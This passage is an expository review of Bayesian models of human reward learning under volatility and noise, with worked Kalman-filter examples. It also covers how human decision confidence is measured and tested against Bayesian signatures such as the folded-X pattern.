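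In another set of experiments, the statistics of a simple decision task changed partway through, and models that tracked only the recent statistics failed to reproduce people's choices afterwards. Koblinger explains these choices with an ideal observer that weighs competing explanations of what had changed. The history of changes people had seen influenced which explanation they seemed to adopt. The first six of these experiments appeared in another researcher's thesis in 2018, before Koblinger's model, so the model explains those data after the fact. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the transfer tests. Someone with a full internal model should be able to combine a learned prior with a familiar cue even if they have never seen the two paired, but Lin and colleagues' participants made only about half of the adjustment this required.

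## Comparing human reward learning with an ideal learner

In the experiments on movement, people learned a prior that usually stayed the same for hundreds of trials. Rewards in everyday life rarely stay constant for that long. When a reliable café serves a bad cup of coffee, the customer has to judge whether it was a one-off or the café has got worse. An ideal learner would change its opinion faster if cafés often get worse, and more slowly if the coffee varies a lot from cup to cup. Researchers have tested whether people do the same.

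### The ideal learning rate

Most models of reward learning use some form of the *delta rule*. After each outcome, the learner moves the old estimate part of the way toward what actually happened:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error,

where the *prediction error* is the outcome minus the old estimate. Someone who expects 10 points, gets 14 and has a learning rate of 0.25 will expect 11 points next time. With a learning rate of 1 they would expect 14, and with a rate of 0 they would go on expecting 10.

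The delta rule contains no probabilities and does not specify the learning rate. If the true average reward never changes, the best estimate is the mean of all the outcomes so far, as Nassar (2012) explains in *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference*. The delta rule produces this mean if the learning rate is 1 for the first outcome, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. After a few hundred trials the learner has almost stopped learning, which is a problem if the average then changes.

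Now suppose the true average drifts. On each trial it takes a random Gaussian step with variance V (the volatility variance), and the outcome scatters around it with variance N (the noise variance). Let P be the variance of the learner's belief just before an outcome. The learner is then in the position of the Gaussian observer who combines a prior with a measurement, and the weight on the new outcome is

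k = P / (P + N).

This is the same precision-weighted average as before, written with variances, and also a delta rule with learning rate k. The outcome makes the learner more certain, so the variance shrinks from P to (1 − k)P, which equals kN. Then the true average drifts again, and the variance grows to kN + V before the next outcome. This procedure is called the *Kalman filter*, after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960.

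After enough trials, the shrinking and the growing cancel out, so that P = kN + V. Rearranging the formula for k gives P = kN / (1 − k). Setting the two expressions equal yields

V = k²N / (1 − k).

If the noise variance is 4, a volatility variance of 2 gives a learning rate of 0.5. The belief has a variance of 4 before each outcome and 2 after it, and the drift brings it back to 4. The formula gives these learning rates for other values:

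| | Noise variance 4 | Noise variance 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility variance 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Volatility variance 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

An ideal learner should therefore learn faster when volatility is high and more slowly when noise is high. Its learning rate depends only on the ratio of the two, so doubling both would leave the rate unchanged.

A learner who doesn't know V and N has to estimate them, which is hard because both make the outcomes vary. For example, the noise variance N could be 4 and the volatility variance V could be 2, or N could be 1 and V could be 8. The change from one outcome to the next has a variance of V + 2N, which is 10 in both cases, but the ideal learning rates are 0.50 and 0.90. Only the order of the outcomes distinguishes the two cases. An unusually high outcome tends to be followed by a drop if it came from noise, and by more high outcomes if the average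 has risen.

### Learning faster when rewards keep changing

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested the prediction about volatility. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct. In the 120-trial stable phase, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. In the 170-trial volatile phase, the chance that blue was correct switched between 80 and 20 percent every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants began with the stable phase and half with the volatile phase.

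Each rectangle also showed how many points it would earn if it was correct, and the two amounts always added up to 100. Someone who gives blue a 70 percent chance of being correct should be indifferent when blue is worth 30 points and green 70, because each choice then earns 21 points on average. The researchers could therefore infer a person's estimate from the point values at which the person switched colour, and work out how far that estimate moved after each outcome.

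Their ideal learner tracked the joint probability of the current chance of blue, the volatility, and how readily the volatility changes. At the end of the stable phase, it gave a high probability to a 75 percent chance of blue and low volatility. Fifteen trials after the chance of blue dropped to 20 percent, it split its probability between two explanations. Either nothing had changed and the run of greens was luck, or the environment had become volatile and blue was now unlikely. Twenty-five trials later, it had settled on the new chance of blue but still allowed for further changes, so it would react faster to the next one.

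People learned significantly faster in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, two-sided p ≈ 0.01), whichever phase came first. The researchers also fitted the delta rule to the ideal learner's choices, and the learning rates were within one standard error of the human averages.

The ideal learner also predicted people's choices best, even though it had no adjustable parameters that affected learning. Its log-likelihood was −1432, compared with −1516 for a delta rule with one learning rate per person and −1478 for one with a separate rate for each phase. On the difficult trials, where the two options were worth nearly the same, it predicted 76 percent of choices, compared with 69 and 73 percent for the delta rules. All three models had adjustable parameters for turning estimates into choices, including 36 in the ideal learner.

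This result is weaker evidence that people estimate volatility, because neither of the competing delta rules could change its learning rate within a phase. In 1980, John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall had proposed a simple rule that can, by raising the learning rate after large prediction errors. Suppose the learner has correctly settled on an 80 percent chance of blue. Counting blue as 1 and green as 0, the average size of the error is 0.32. Immediately after the chance of blue drops to 20 percent, the average is 0.68. A learner who follows Pearce and Hall's rule would therefore learn faster after every switch without estimating volatility. Nassar notes that a modest extension of the delta rule can reproduce the higher learning rates in volatile periods as well as a Bayesian model can.

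Changing the noise is a stronger test of whether people learn like the ideal learner. More noise makes prediction errors larger, so a learner who simply reacts to large errors would learn faster, whereas the ideal learner would learn more slowly. Behrens and colleagues' experiment could not test this because the noise was nearly the same in both phases.

In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner. When they saw an outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the ideal learner's estimate of volatility. This relation held after the researchers controlled for ten other quantities, including reaction time and the size of the prediction error. People with a stronger effect also had higher learning rates on average. But with only 60 trials per phase, the difference in learning rate between phases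 was only a trend in the scanner. The ideal learner's uncertainty about the chance of reward also explained the activity, partly independently of volatility. The results therefore suggest that this region helps determine how much an outcome should count, but they don't show which quantity its activity represents.

### When the average jumps

The probability of blue jumped from one value to another, but the ideal learner was designed for a probability that drifts. Behrens and colleagues also built a version designed for jumps, but the two versions predicted different choices on only 9 of 580 trials. A single blue or green outcome gives little information about a probability, so these choices are a poor way to study how people detect a jump. Numerical outcomes are better, because a single number far from the rest can reveal a jump immediately.

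In an experiment that Nassar, Robert Wilson and two collaborators published in 2010, 28 people predicted the next number in a series between 0 and 300. The numbers scattered around an average that jumped about once every 25 trials, and the SD of the scatter was 5, 15, 25 or 35, depending on the block. After each number, people moved a bar from their old prediction toward the new number. Someone who had predicted 120, saw 160 and moved to 130 had a learning rate of 10/40, or 0.25, on that trial. The researchers could therefore measure the learning rate directly instead of inferring it from many choices.

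It is simple to work out how a learner should respond to jumps if they know how many earlier numbers, r, come from the current average. If the average has just jumped, only the newest number is relevant and the learning rate should be 1. If it has not, the newest number is one of r + 1 equally good ones and the rate should be 1/(r + 1). Weighting the two by the probability of a jump gives

learning rate = P(jump) + [1 − P(jump)] / (r + 1).

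Bayes' rule supplies the probability of a jump. Suppose the learner has seen nine numbers since the last jump, expects a jump on 4 percent of trials, and considers every new average equally likely. The learning rate then depends on the size of the error and on the noise:

| Prediction error | Learning rate if noise SD is 10 | Learning rate if noise SD is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
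| 40 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The Kalman filter's learning rate does not depend on the size of the latest error when the noise and volatility are known. By contrast, an error of 40 should make the ideal learner start almost afresh if the noise is low, but should hardly matter if the noise is high.

People's learning rates rose after unexpectedly large errors and then declined over the following trials, as this account predicts. Some people followed nearly every new number, while others mostly ignored them. The researchers explained these differences by assuming that each person expected jumps at a different frequency. They inferred those frequencies from the same predictions they were trying to explain.

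A learner who doesn't know when the last jump occurred has to consider every possibility. If the frequency of jumps is also unknown, the exact solution needs at least (t + 1)³ separate predictions after t trials, which is more than 8 million after 200 trials. Nobody supposes that people do this, so Nassar and his collaborators used a simplified model that keeps only the average of the possible values of r. In *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013) simplified the problem further and showed that combining a small number of delta rules, which is much simpler than the exact solution, can come close to that solution and also match people's performance.

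### How much people need to be told

Nassar and colleagues told participants that the process generating the numbers was noisy and would change. Behrens and colleagues gave a weaker hint, saying that the chance of each colour depended only on recent outcomes. Such hints give participants part of the ideal learner's model of the task, and people may do much worse without them.

Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011) examined this in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*. Over about 500 trials, people chose among six locations on a board, each of which could bring a gain, a loss or nothing. The probabilities jumped from time to time, four times as often for the three red locations as for the three blue ones. An ideal learner has to distinguish three kinds of uncertainty here. *Risk* is the scatter in outcomes that remains even when the learner knows the probabilities. *Estimation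 uncertainty* comes from having seen too few outcomes. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) illustrates the difference with a pastry that tastes slightly different each time. The variation in taste is risk, and being unsure of the average taste after trying only a few is estimation uncertainty. The third kind, *unexpected uncertainty*, is the possibility that the probabilities have jumped, which corresponds to volatility.

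Thirty people received a full description of the game, except for the probabilities and when and how often they jumped. A Bayesian model predicted these people's choices better than delta rules did, and Pearce and Hall's rule did worst. Another group of 43 learned only the rules of play, and the Bayesian model predicted their choices no better than the delta rule did. A third group learned everything except that the probabilities could jump. The researchers warned this group that the description was incomplete, but the delta rule still did slightly better than the Bayesian model.

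Most people in the two groups that had not heard about the jumps did not notice them. Many said red and blue locations were equally difficult to learn about. One person, after a series of losses at a location that had been good, "tried to be rational and stay". Staying would have been sensible if the probabilities were fixed, so the person may have been reasoning well from a false assumption.

The comparison between groups is weakened because the researchers invited people from the group that had learned only the rules to take part in the other two, so some of the fully informed participants may also have had more practice. The outcome still limits what one can conclude from the Bayesian model's success. People can behave as if they were tracking jumps when an experimenter has told them to expect jumps, but they don't reliably discover for themselves that jumps occur.

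Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts also point out a confound in Behrens and colleagues' experiment, where risk fell as volatility rose. The effect is probably small. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.19 at the stable phase's 75 percent and 0.16 at the volatile phase's 80 percent. In the Kalman formula, that drop would raise a learning rate of 0.20 only to about 0.21. Behrens and colleagues had also chosen the higher probability so that outcomes would seem equally predictable in both phases, given the learner's confusion around each switch.

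### Mistaking noise for change

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, varied volatility and noise independently. Seventy people chose between two shapes, each of which brought a win and a loss. The two shapes' wins added up to £1, as did their losses, so people could work out what the other shape would have brought. In volatile blocks, the average amount for a shape switched between a low range (25 to 40 pence) and a high one (60 to 75 pence) every 9 to 15 trials. In stable blocks, the average stayed the same. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 35 pence. Stable blocks with high noise therefore covered a similar range of amounts to volatile blocks with low noise, and people could distinguish them only by the order of the outcomes.

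People learned faster when volatility was high, but noise had no significant overall effect on their learning rates (p = 0.43). In stable blocks, they learned significantly faster when there was more noise (p = 0.03). Pulcu and Browning's ideal learner correctly learned faster when volatility was high and slower when noise was high, though volatility had a much stronger effect.

The researchers then impaired the ideal learner to see what would make it behave like people. When they removed its ability to follow changes in noise, it treated all variation as volatility and sped up its learning far too much in noisy blocks. When they removed its ability to follow changes in volatility, it slowed its learning in volatile blocks. Neither version resembled people. The intact model spread its beliefs about volatility and noise over as many as 20 possible levels of each. In a third, milder impairment,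 the researchers reduced the number of levels, to as few as two ("high" and "low"), until the model's choices matched a given person's as closely as possible.

This coarsened model reproduced the human pattern of responding clearly to volatility but not to noise. The fitting process left fewer levels for noise than for volatility, and the model then tended to misclassify high noise as high volatility. Its mean BIC was 235 per person, compared with 246 for a delta rule with constant learning rates for wins and losses and 281 for a delta rule with separate rates in every block.

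Those scores are weaker evidence for the coarsened model than they seem. With about 300 trials per person, BIC adds nearly 6 points for each parameter, so the 18 parameters of the block-by-block delta rule account for roughly 100 of its 281 points. Without this penalty, it would score better than the coarsened model, which has five parameters. Neither delta rule could change its learning rate from trial to trial, so the comparison again did not include a simple rule that learns faster after surprises.

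At first, the coarsening looks like a repair to a failed model rather than an explanation. The ideal learner predicted an effect of noise that people didn't show, and the researchers added an adjustable imperfection that removed it. They set the degree of coarsening using the same choices that supplied the learning rates, and they acknowledge that the model may match those rates better simply because of this. They also relabelled the trials using the coarsened model's estimates and found that people learned faster when "volatility" was high and "noise" was low. This result also depends partly on the fit to those choices.

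Pulcu and Browning's explanation could have failed some of their other checks. They fitted a version of the ideal learner whose estimate of the average reward was coarse, rather than its estimate of uncertainty, and it did not reproduce people's learning rates. They also measured pupil size in 36 participants, because pupils tend to widen when people revise their beliefs. The coarsened model's estimate of noise explained some variation in pupil size that the intact model missed, but only just significantly (p = 0.04), and its estimate of volatility explained nothing extra. The most persuasive check used outcomes from an earlier experiment by Nassar's group, in which people did learn more slowly when noise was high. The noise in that experiment had an SD of 5 or 10 while the average jumped by about 100, so noise was easy to distinguish from a change in the average. When Pulcu and Browning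 ran their fitted models on that design, the models also learned more slowly when noise was high. The same imperfection therefore accounts for opposite results in two tasks, not only for the original data.

People have also adjusted to noise when an experimenter displayed its level on the screen. This suggests that they can use the noise level but have trouble estimating it from a sequence of outcomes. But this trouble may have a cause other than a coarse representation of noise, and Pulcu and Browning say that their model does not identify the mechanism.

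A wrong assumption about how rewards change could have a similar effect. Pulcu and Browning did not tell people how the task was structured. Someone who expects sudden jumps and underestimates the noise would mistake many large random errors for jumps, and so would learn faster in noisy blocks. Pulcu and Browning's ideal learner instead assumed gradual drift, although the averages in the volatile blocks jumped.

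*Environmental dynamics shape human learning* (2026) reports that people can do better when they know what to expect. Thirty people tracked a target whose average position jumped, and another 30 tracked one whose average position drifted. Both groups were told beforehand how the target would move. Learning rates rose steeply with the size of the error for the target that jumped and much less for the one that drifted, as a Bayesian model predicts. People could also choose a wider paddle to catch more scattered targets. They used it for a long time after the noise increased but only briefly after the average jumped, so they were not simply confusing noise with change.

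That experiment's model also has a part that may not be Bayesian. People often left the paddle where it was after a small error, and the researchers reproduced this with a rule that makes small movements less likely. A reviewer objected that a fully Bayesian learner would hardly ever have a learning rate of exactly zero, and asked whether the rule was a heuristic. One can defend the rule as accounting for the effort of moving, but that adds another assumption to the model.

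### Letting surprise set the learning rate

Simpler models change the learning rate without estimating either volatility or noise. Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, propose a formula that converts the size of each prediction error directly into a learning rate:

learning rate = exp(−δ × (−ln |error|)^λ),

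where errors range from −1 to 1 and the researchers fit δ and λ to each person's choices. When λ is close to zero, the learning rate is nearly constant and the model reduces to the ordinary delta rule. When δ is 2 and λ is 1, the learning rate is the square of the error. An error of 0.2 then gives a rate of 0.04, and an error of 0.8 gives a rate of 0.64.

With these values, a learner in Behrens and colleagues' task who had settled on an 80 percent chance of blue would have an average learning rate of 0.16. Just after the chance dropped to 20 percent, the average would rise to 0.52. A rule that uses only the latest error therefore produces the higher learning rate in volatile periods that Behrens and colleagues took as evidence that people estimate volatility.

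More noise also produces larger errors, so the same rule makes a learner learn faster in noisy conditions. People made this mistake in Pulcu and Browning's stable blocks. The rule is less able to explain experiments in which people learn more slowly when noise is high. Ikwunne and colleagues suggest, for a related version of the model, that the parameter governing how steeply the learning rate rises could depend on the noise. The learner would then have to estimate the noise to set the parameter, which would make the model much less simple and harder to distinguish from a Bayesian one.

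A good comparison would test this formula, Pearce and Hall's rule and the coarsened ideal learner on the same people, with noise that is easy to recognise in some blocks and hard in others. The coarsened model predicts that noise will slow people's learning only when they can recognise it. A rule with fixed parameters that depends only on the size of the error predicts that noise will speed up learning in both kinds of block.

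### A task in which people learned more slowly

Most evidence that people learn faster in volatile conditions comes from tasks in which they choose between options shown side by side. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, Lloyd, McKay and Furl (2025) used a task in which people decide when to move on. They recruited 181 people, about half of them aged 16 or 17, to collect apples in two virtual orchards. Each tree yielded fewer apples with every harvest, and travelling to a new one took six seconds. A good forager leaves a tree when its next harvest would fall below the orchard's average yield, and so has to learn that average.

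In the stable orchard, new trees held about 10 apples throughout. The volatile orchard alternated every 30 decisions between a rich state, with about 13 apples on a new tree, and a poor state, with about 7. The researchers found in simulations that a forager should have a higher learning rate in the volatile orchard, and they registered that prediction before looking at the data. But people's fitted learning rates were significantly lower there than in the stable orchard (p = 0.001).

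Their choices were also more random in the volatile orchard, by a much larger margin. In the simulations, some extra randomness was useful there because it leads a forager to try new trees and discover that conditions have changed. People whose choices became more random in the volatile orchard also collected somewhat more apples (r = 0.19). Lloyd and colleagues conclude that people adapted to volatility through randomness rather than the learning rate, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

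The apparent randomness may have another cause. The model predicted the next harvest from the average rate at which all the trees so far had run out. Each harvest was about 94 percent of the last in the rich state and about 76 percent in the poor state, so just after a switch the average was out of date. A person who noticed the faster decline after a switch to the poor state would leave earlier than the model predicted, and the fit could count this good decision as random. The volatile orchard also lasted only seven minutes, so at three seconds per harvest it could change state at most four times. The result is a reason to doubt that volatility always raises the learning rate, but it does not clearly show that people learned more slowly.

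*Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* (2026) argues that Kalman filters and similar standard models require learning to speed up as uncertainty or surprise grows. If some people's learning slows down instead, these models cannot describe them, whatever parameters the researcher chooses.

### Random errors that look like adaptation

Most of these models explain people's unpredictability by assuming that the learner calculates an exact estimate but sometimes picks the option that seems worse. But the calculation itself could be noisy. Jan Drugowitsch, Valentin Wyart and their collaborators tested this in 2016 with a task in which people combined several ambiguous visual cues to make a choice. In *Computational precision of mental inference as critical source of human choice suboptimality*, they attributed most of the suboptimal choices to errors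 in combining the cues, rather than in seeing them or selecting a response. Random imprecision accounted for about two-thirds of the error in combining cues, and systematic departures from Bayes' rule accounted for the rest.

Charles Findling, Wyart and others extended the idea to reward learning in 2019, in *Computational noise in reward-guided learning drives behavioral variability in volatile environments*. They added a random error to each update of the delta rule. They found that errors in learning caused most choices of an option that seemed to be worth less, which researchers often attribute to exploration. In those cases, the person had chosen the option that was better according to their own slightly wrong estimate.

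An error in choosing affects only one trial, but an error in learning carries over into later estimates. With a learning rate of 0.2, 80 percent of the error remains after the next outcome and about half after three. If learning errors also grow with the size of the update, they will be largest in volatile conditions, where people revise their estimates most. People would then seem to choose more randomly in those conditions, even though they had not adopted randomness as a strategy.

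Random errors may even make it unnecessary to estimate volatility. In *Imprecise neural computations as a source of adaptive behaviour in volatile environments* (2021), Findling, Nicolas Chopin and Etienne Koechlin described a model learner that does not infer volatility but makes random errors in its computations, which grow with the size of the change in belief. The model adapted almost as well as an ideal learner and explained people's choices better than models that infer volatility.

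The Kalman equations show how such adaptation is possible. An error in the stored estimate adds to the learner's uncertainty in the same way as a drift in the true average. Suppose the noise variance is 4, the learner believes that the average never changes, and its belief has a variance of 0.4 after the latest outcome. Each update introduces an error with an SD half the size of the update, and the learner allows for these errors. After an update of 0.4 units, the variance rises to 0.44 and the next learning rate is 0.10. After an update of 4 units, the variance rises to 4.4 and the next learning rate is 0.52. The learner therefore learns faster after a large surprise, even though it does not model volatility.

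This learner still combines a prior with new evidence by Bayes' rule, so its success would count against the specific claim that people infer how volatile the world is, but not against Bayesian learning in general. Experimenters can test for random errors in the computation by giving people the same sequence of outcomes twice, far enough apart that they don't recognise it. A systematic mistake, such as a wrong prior about volatility, should lead to the same choices both times. Random errors in learning should make the choices differ, and because those errors carry over to later trials, the differences should come in runs rather than on scattered single trials.

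## Collecting confidence reports and checking them for Bayesian patterns

In the experiments on pointing, choosing and learning, researchers had to infer people's beliefs from their responses. Asking people how confident they are seems more direct. According to the *Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, *decision confidence* (a person's certainty that a choice just made is correct) reflects the posterior probability, given by Bayes' rule, that the choice is correct. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* describes this as the leading theory of confidence, but says behavioural tests of it have given mixed results.

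### The probability of being correct

Consider again the striped pattern that tilts left or right, with both tilts equally common. Let x be the internal evidence, measured from the midpoint in units of the noise SD. In these units the two bell curves lie d′ apart and each has an SD of 1, so the earlier formula for the log posterior odds reduces to

log odds that the pattern tilts right = d′ × x.

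The observer answers "right" when x is positive and "left" when it is negative, so the log odds of being correct are d′ times the distance of the evidence from the midpoint. As a probability, this is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′ × |x|)).

For evidence 1 SD from the midpoint, the probability that the choice is correct is about 62 percent if d′ is 0.5, 73 percent if d′ is 1 and 88 percent if d′ is 2. Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015), in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, point out that the sign of the log odds gives the choice and their size gives the confidence.

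In an *evidence-strength model*, confidence depends directly on the internal evidence, here the distance |x|, and the observer computes no probability. If every trial is equally difficult, more distant evidence always means a higher probability of being correct, so both models predict the same ranking of trials by confidence. Their predictions differ when difficulty varies and the observer can tell how difficult each trial is. Evidence at 1 SD with a d′ of 2 and evidence at 2 SDs with a d′ of 1 both give an 88 percent probability of being correct. A Bayesian observer would be equally confident in both cases, while an evidence-strength observer would be more confident in the second. The experimenter can't observe the evidence on any single trial, so has to compare averages over many trials.

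### Choosing how to ask

To measure confidence, researchers either ask for a rating or offer a bet, as *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence* explains. In the usual bet, a person who has just made a choice can take a small, certain reward instead of a larger one that depends on being correct. If a correct choice pays 1 point and the safe option pays 0.7, someone who wants to maximize points should take the safe option whenever the probability of being correct is below 70 percent. Bets also work with animals, and Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) used them to study monkeys in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*. But bets also depend on how someone feels about risk. If the value of a reward to them grows only with the square root of the points, they should take the safe option whenever that probability is below 84 percent, and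 will look less confident than they are.

In *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016) asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They avoided asking for probabilities because people may be poor at putting a feeling into percentages.

Another option is to pay people under a rule that rewards honest probability reports. For example, a person who reports a probability r that their choice is correct could earn 1 − (1 − r)² points if it is correct and 1 − r² if it is wrong. If the person's real probability is q, reporting r instead lowers their average earnings by (r − q)² points. The incentive is weak, however, because someone who believes 80 percent and reports 70 percent loses only 0.01 points per trial on average.

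Payment and feedback can also train people to give the answers that the experiment is testing for, because people can learn by trial and error which rating suits which kind of trial. Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), describes a study in which people were falsely told during training that they were doing better or worse than others, which changed their later confidence but not their accuracy. Without feedback, however, people may misjudge how noisy their senses are in an unfamiliar task, and someone who applies Bayes' rule to a mistaken noise level will give the wrong confidence.

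The experimenter must also decide when to ask for the confidence rating. If people give it after choosing, they have time to notice a mistake, which lowers their confidence on errors in a way that a model of the original decision doesn't include. Recording both answers with a single button press removes this delay. Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, used four buttons, one for each combination of choice and high or low confidence, but they acknowledge that people may still have decided first and judged their confidence afterwards. Sanders and colleagues prefer separate responses, with the stimulus ending at the choice. They suspect that in an earlier study, where one eye movement gave both answers, people were working out their confidence while new evidence was still arriving.

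Even with a careful procedure, some factors unrelated to the current evidence still influence confidence reports. Rahnev reviews experiments showing that confidence on one trial carries over to the next, even when the next trial involves a different task.

### What a rating of 4 means

If two people each have a 75 percent probability of being correct, one may press 3 and the other 5, and neither is wrong, because nobody told them what probability each number stands for. Meyniel and colleagues distinguish the absolute accuracy of confidence, which is how well it matches some objective quantity, from its relative accuracy, which is whether it rises and falls sensibly from trial to trial. Researchers can test only relative accuracy with an uncalibrated scale, by checking whether people give higher ratings to choices that are more likely to be correct, as a Bayesian observer should.

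If people report their confidence as percentages, the experimenter can check whether they are right 80 percent of the time when they say "80 percent". Early research did this and found both overconfidence and underconfidence. Rahnev notes that a general habit of giving high or low ratings could explain these findings, so they reveal little about how people form their confidence. Good calibration is also weak evidence for the Bayesian account if people have had feedback.

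In a model, the mapping is a set of criteria, which can lie on a scale of evidence or of probability. With a d′ of 1, criteria at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 SDs from the midpoint are equivalent to criteria at probabilities of 62, 73, 82 and 88 percent. So if the task has only one level of difficulty, an evidence-strength model with suitably placed criteria can match every prediction of the Bayesian model.

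Sanders and colleagues avoided fitting the criteria by giving their model the same distribution of ratings as each person. If someone pressed 5 on a fifth of all trials, the model gave a 5 on the fifth of trials where its confidence was highest. They call the result parameter-free, which is fair in the sense that they did not tune the mapping to improve the fit on correct trials and errors. But because the model copies how often each person used each rating, this method can't test whether that person was overconfident.

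### Four proposed signatures

Because fitting a model involves so many choices, researchers have looked for simple patterns that would reveal Bayesian confidence directly. Sanders and colleagues simulated an observer who reports the posterior probability of being correct, and found four. Choices made with higher confidence are more often correct. At any given difficulty, high-confidence choices are more accurate than low-confidence ones. When the evidence favours neither answer, average confidence is 75 percent. As the task gets easier, confidence rises on correct trials but falls on errors. In a companion paper the same year, Balázs Hangya and the other two researchers derived patterns of this kind mathematically.

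To look for the four Bayesian patterns in people, Sanders and colleagues played a stream of clicks to each ear and asked which stream was faster. The rates ranged from 50 clicks per second in both ears to 65 in one and 35 in the other. Five people completed 22,427 trials with feedback, and each showed all four patterns. A simple rule that derives confidence from reaction time could not explain the results, because reaction times on errors followed different patterns in different people.

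The signatures appeared again in a second task, in which 27 people judged which of two countries had more inhabitants. They had no prior training and received no feedback, so they are unlikely to have learned to produce the signatures during the experiment.

The model matched the overall pattern of the ratings better than the details. To fit the click-task ratings more closely, Sanders and colleagues mixed each computed confidence value with one drawn at random from the model's other trials. The best fits gave the computed value an average weight of 0.57 and the random value 0.43. They interpret the random part as noise in reporting, though it could also hide a systematic difference between people and the model.

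An ideal observer would average 75 percent confidence on neutral evidence, so this figure need not indicate overconfidence, even though people can only guess on such trials. Suppose the observer knows only that tilts of every size are equally common in both directions. Its posterior for the tilt is then a bell curve centred on the measurement, and its confidence is the share of the curve on the chosen side of zero tilt. When a pattern has no tilt, the observer cannot tell this from its noisy measurement. The noise makes every share from 50 to 100 percent equally likely, so confidence averages 75 percent.

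This is a sensible explanation of the *hard-easy effect*, the finding that people seem overconfident on hard trials and underconfident on easy ones. But the 75 percent figure depends on the range of stimuli. If an ideal observer expects only two tilts, one to each side, and then sees an untilted pattern, its average confidence will be about 67 percent when the expected tilts give a d′ of 1, and about 78 percent when they give a d′ of 2.

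### The folded-X pattern

Researchers have relied most on a signature called the *folded-X pattern*, in which confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors as the task gets easier. The name comes from the graph, where the two lines start together and spread apart like the right half of an X.

An easier task makes people less sure of their mistakes because the evidence behind those mistakes is usually weaker. When the pattern tilts clearly to the right, a person answers "left" only if noise has pushed the evidence across the midpoint, and it seldom lands far beyond. When the tilt is slight, noise can easily push the evidence a long way to the wrong side. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* gives the same explanation and shows that three different models of confidence all produce this effect.

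Whether a Bayesian observer shows this pattern depends on what the observer knows about how difficult the trials are. The next table compares two ideal observers. One knows only that all sizes of tilt are equally common. The other learns the size of the tilt, but not its direction, before each trial. Both make exactly the same choices.

| Size of tilt (noise SDs) | Correct choices | Size unknown: confidence when right | Size unknown: confidence when wrong | Size known: confidence when right | Size known: confidence when wrong |
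|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 68% | 87% | 71% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 64% | 98% | 75% |

The observer who doesn't know the size of the tilt shows the folded X. The observer who knows it becomes more confident on errors as the task gets easier, because even weak evidence supports a choice more strongly when the tilt is large. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, so the folded X is not necessary for Bayesian confidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, reached this conclusion with a more general model. They found that the folded X arises in the special case where the observer has no reliable information about how discriminable each stimulus is.

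The pattern is also not sufficient to show that confidence is Bayesian, because an evidence-strength observer, who reports only the distance of the evidence from the midpoint, produces it too. From the smallest tilt to the largest, that distance averages 0.80, 1.29 and 2.06 SDs on correct trials and 0.80, 0.53 and 0.37 SDs on errors. The other signatures do not separate the two accounts any better, since confidence predicts accuracy under any rule that gives higher ratings to stronger evidence. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* therefore concludes that Sanders and colleagues' experiment could not determine whether confidence is Bayesian.

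*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* reports a more recent experiment with 60 people. When the task became easier, average confidence ratings rose from 3.39 to 3.66 on correct trials and fell from 2.74 to 2.68 on errors. The researchers compared seven models of how people compute confidence, some Bayesian and some not. All seven predicted this folded-X pattern, so the pattern alone can't show whether the computation is Bayesian.

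### When people show the folded X

In *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern* (2026), Xue, Fung and Rahnev tested whether the way an experimenter makes a task easier determines which confidence pattern appears. People saw stripes for a tenth of a second, said whether they were tilted clockwise or counterclockwise of 45°, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers independently varied the stripes' contrast, which changes how clearly people see them, and their angle from 45°, which changes only how far they are from the boundary between the two answers. Each had three levels. In a second experiment, people judged the direction of moving dots, and the researchers varied the proportion of dots that moved together instead of the contrast.

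The analysis covered 55 people in the first experiment and 17 in the second. The slopes below give the average change in confidence, in rating points, for each step toward an easier level:

| What made the task easier | Stripes: correct | Stripes: errors | Dots: correct | Dots: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger angle | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Clearer stimulus | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.29 | +0.16 |

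Larger angles produced the folded X, while clearer stimuli raised confidence on both correct trials and errors. The slopes for errors were significant for the stripes but just missed significance for the dots (p = 0.057 and 0.077), which were tested on far fewer people.

A Bayesian account can accommodate both results. People can see at once whether a pattern is faint, so when contrast varies they resemble the ideal observer who knows the difficulty. When the angle varies, they resemble the observer who doesn't know the difficulty, because they can't see separately how large the angle is. An earlier experiment supports this explanation. It varied the contrast of the stripes but added visual noise to keep the overall contrast of the image constant. This made the quality of the stimulus hard for people to judge, and their confidence reports showed the folded X.

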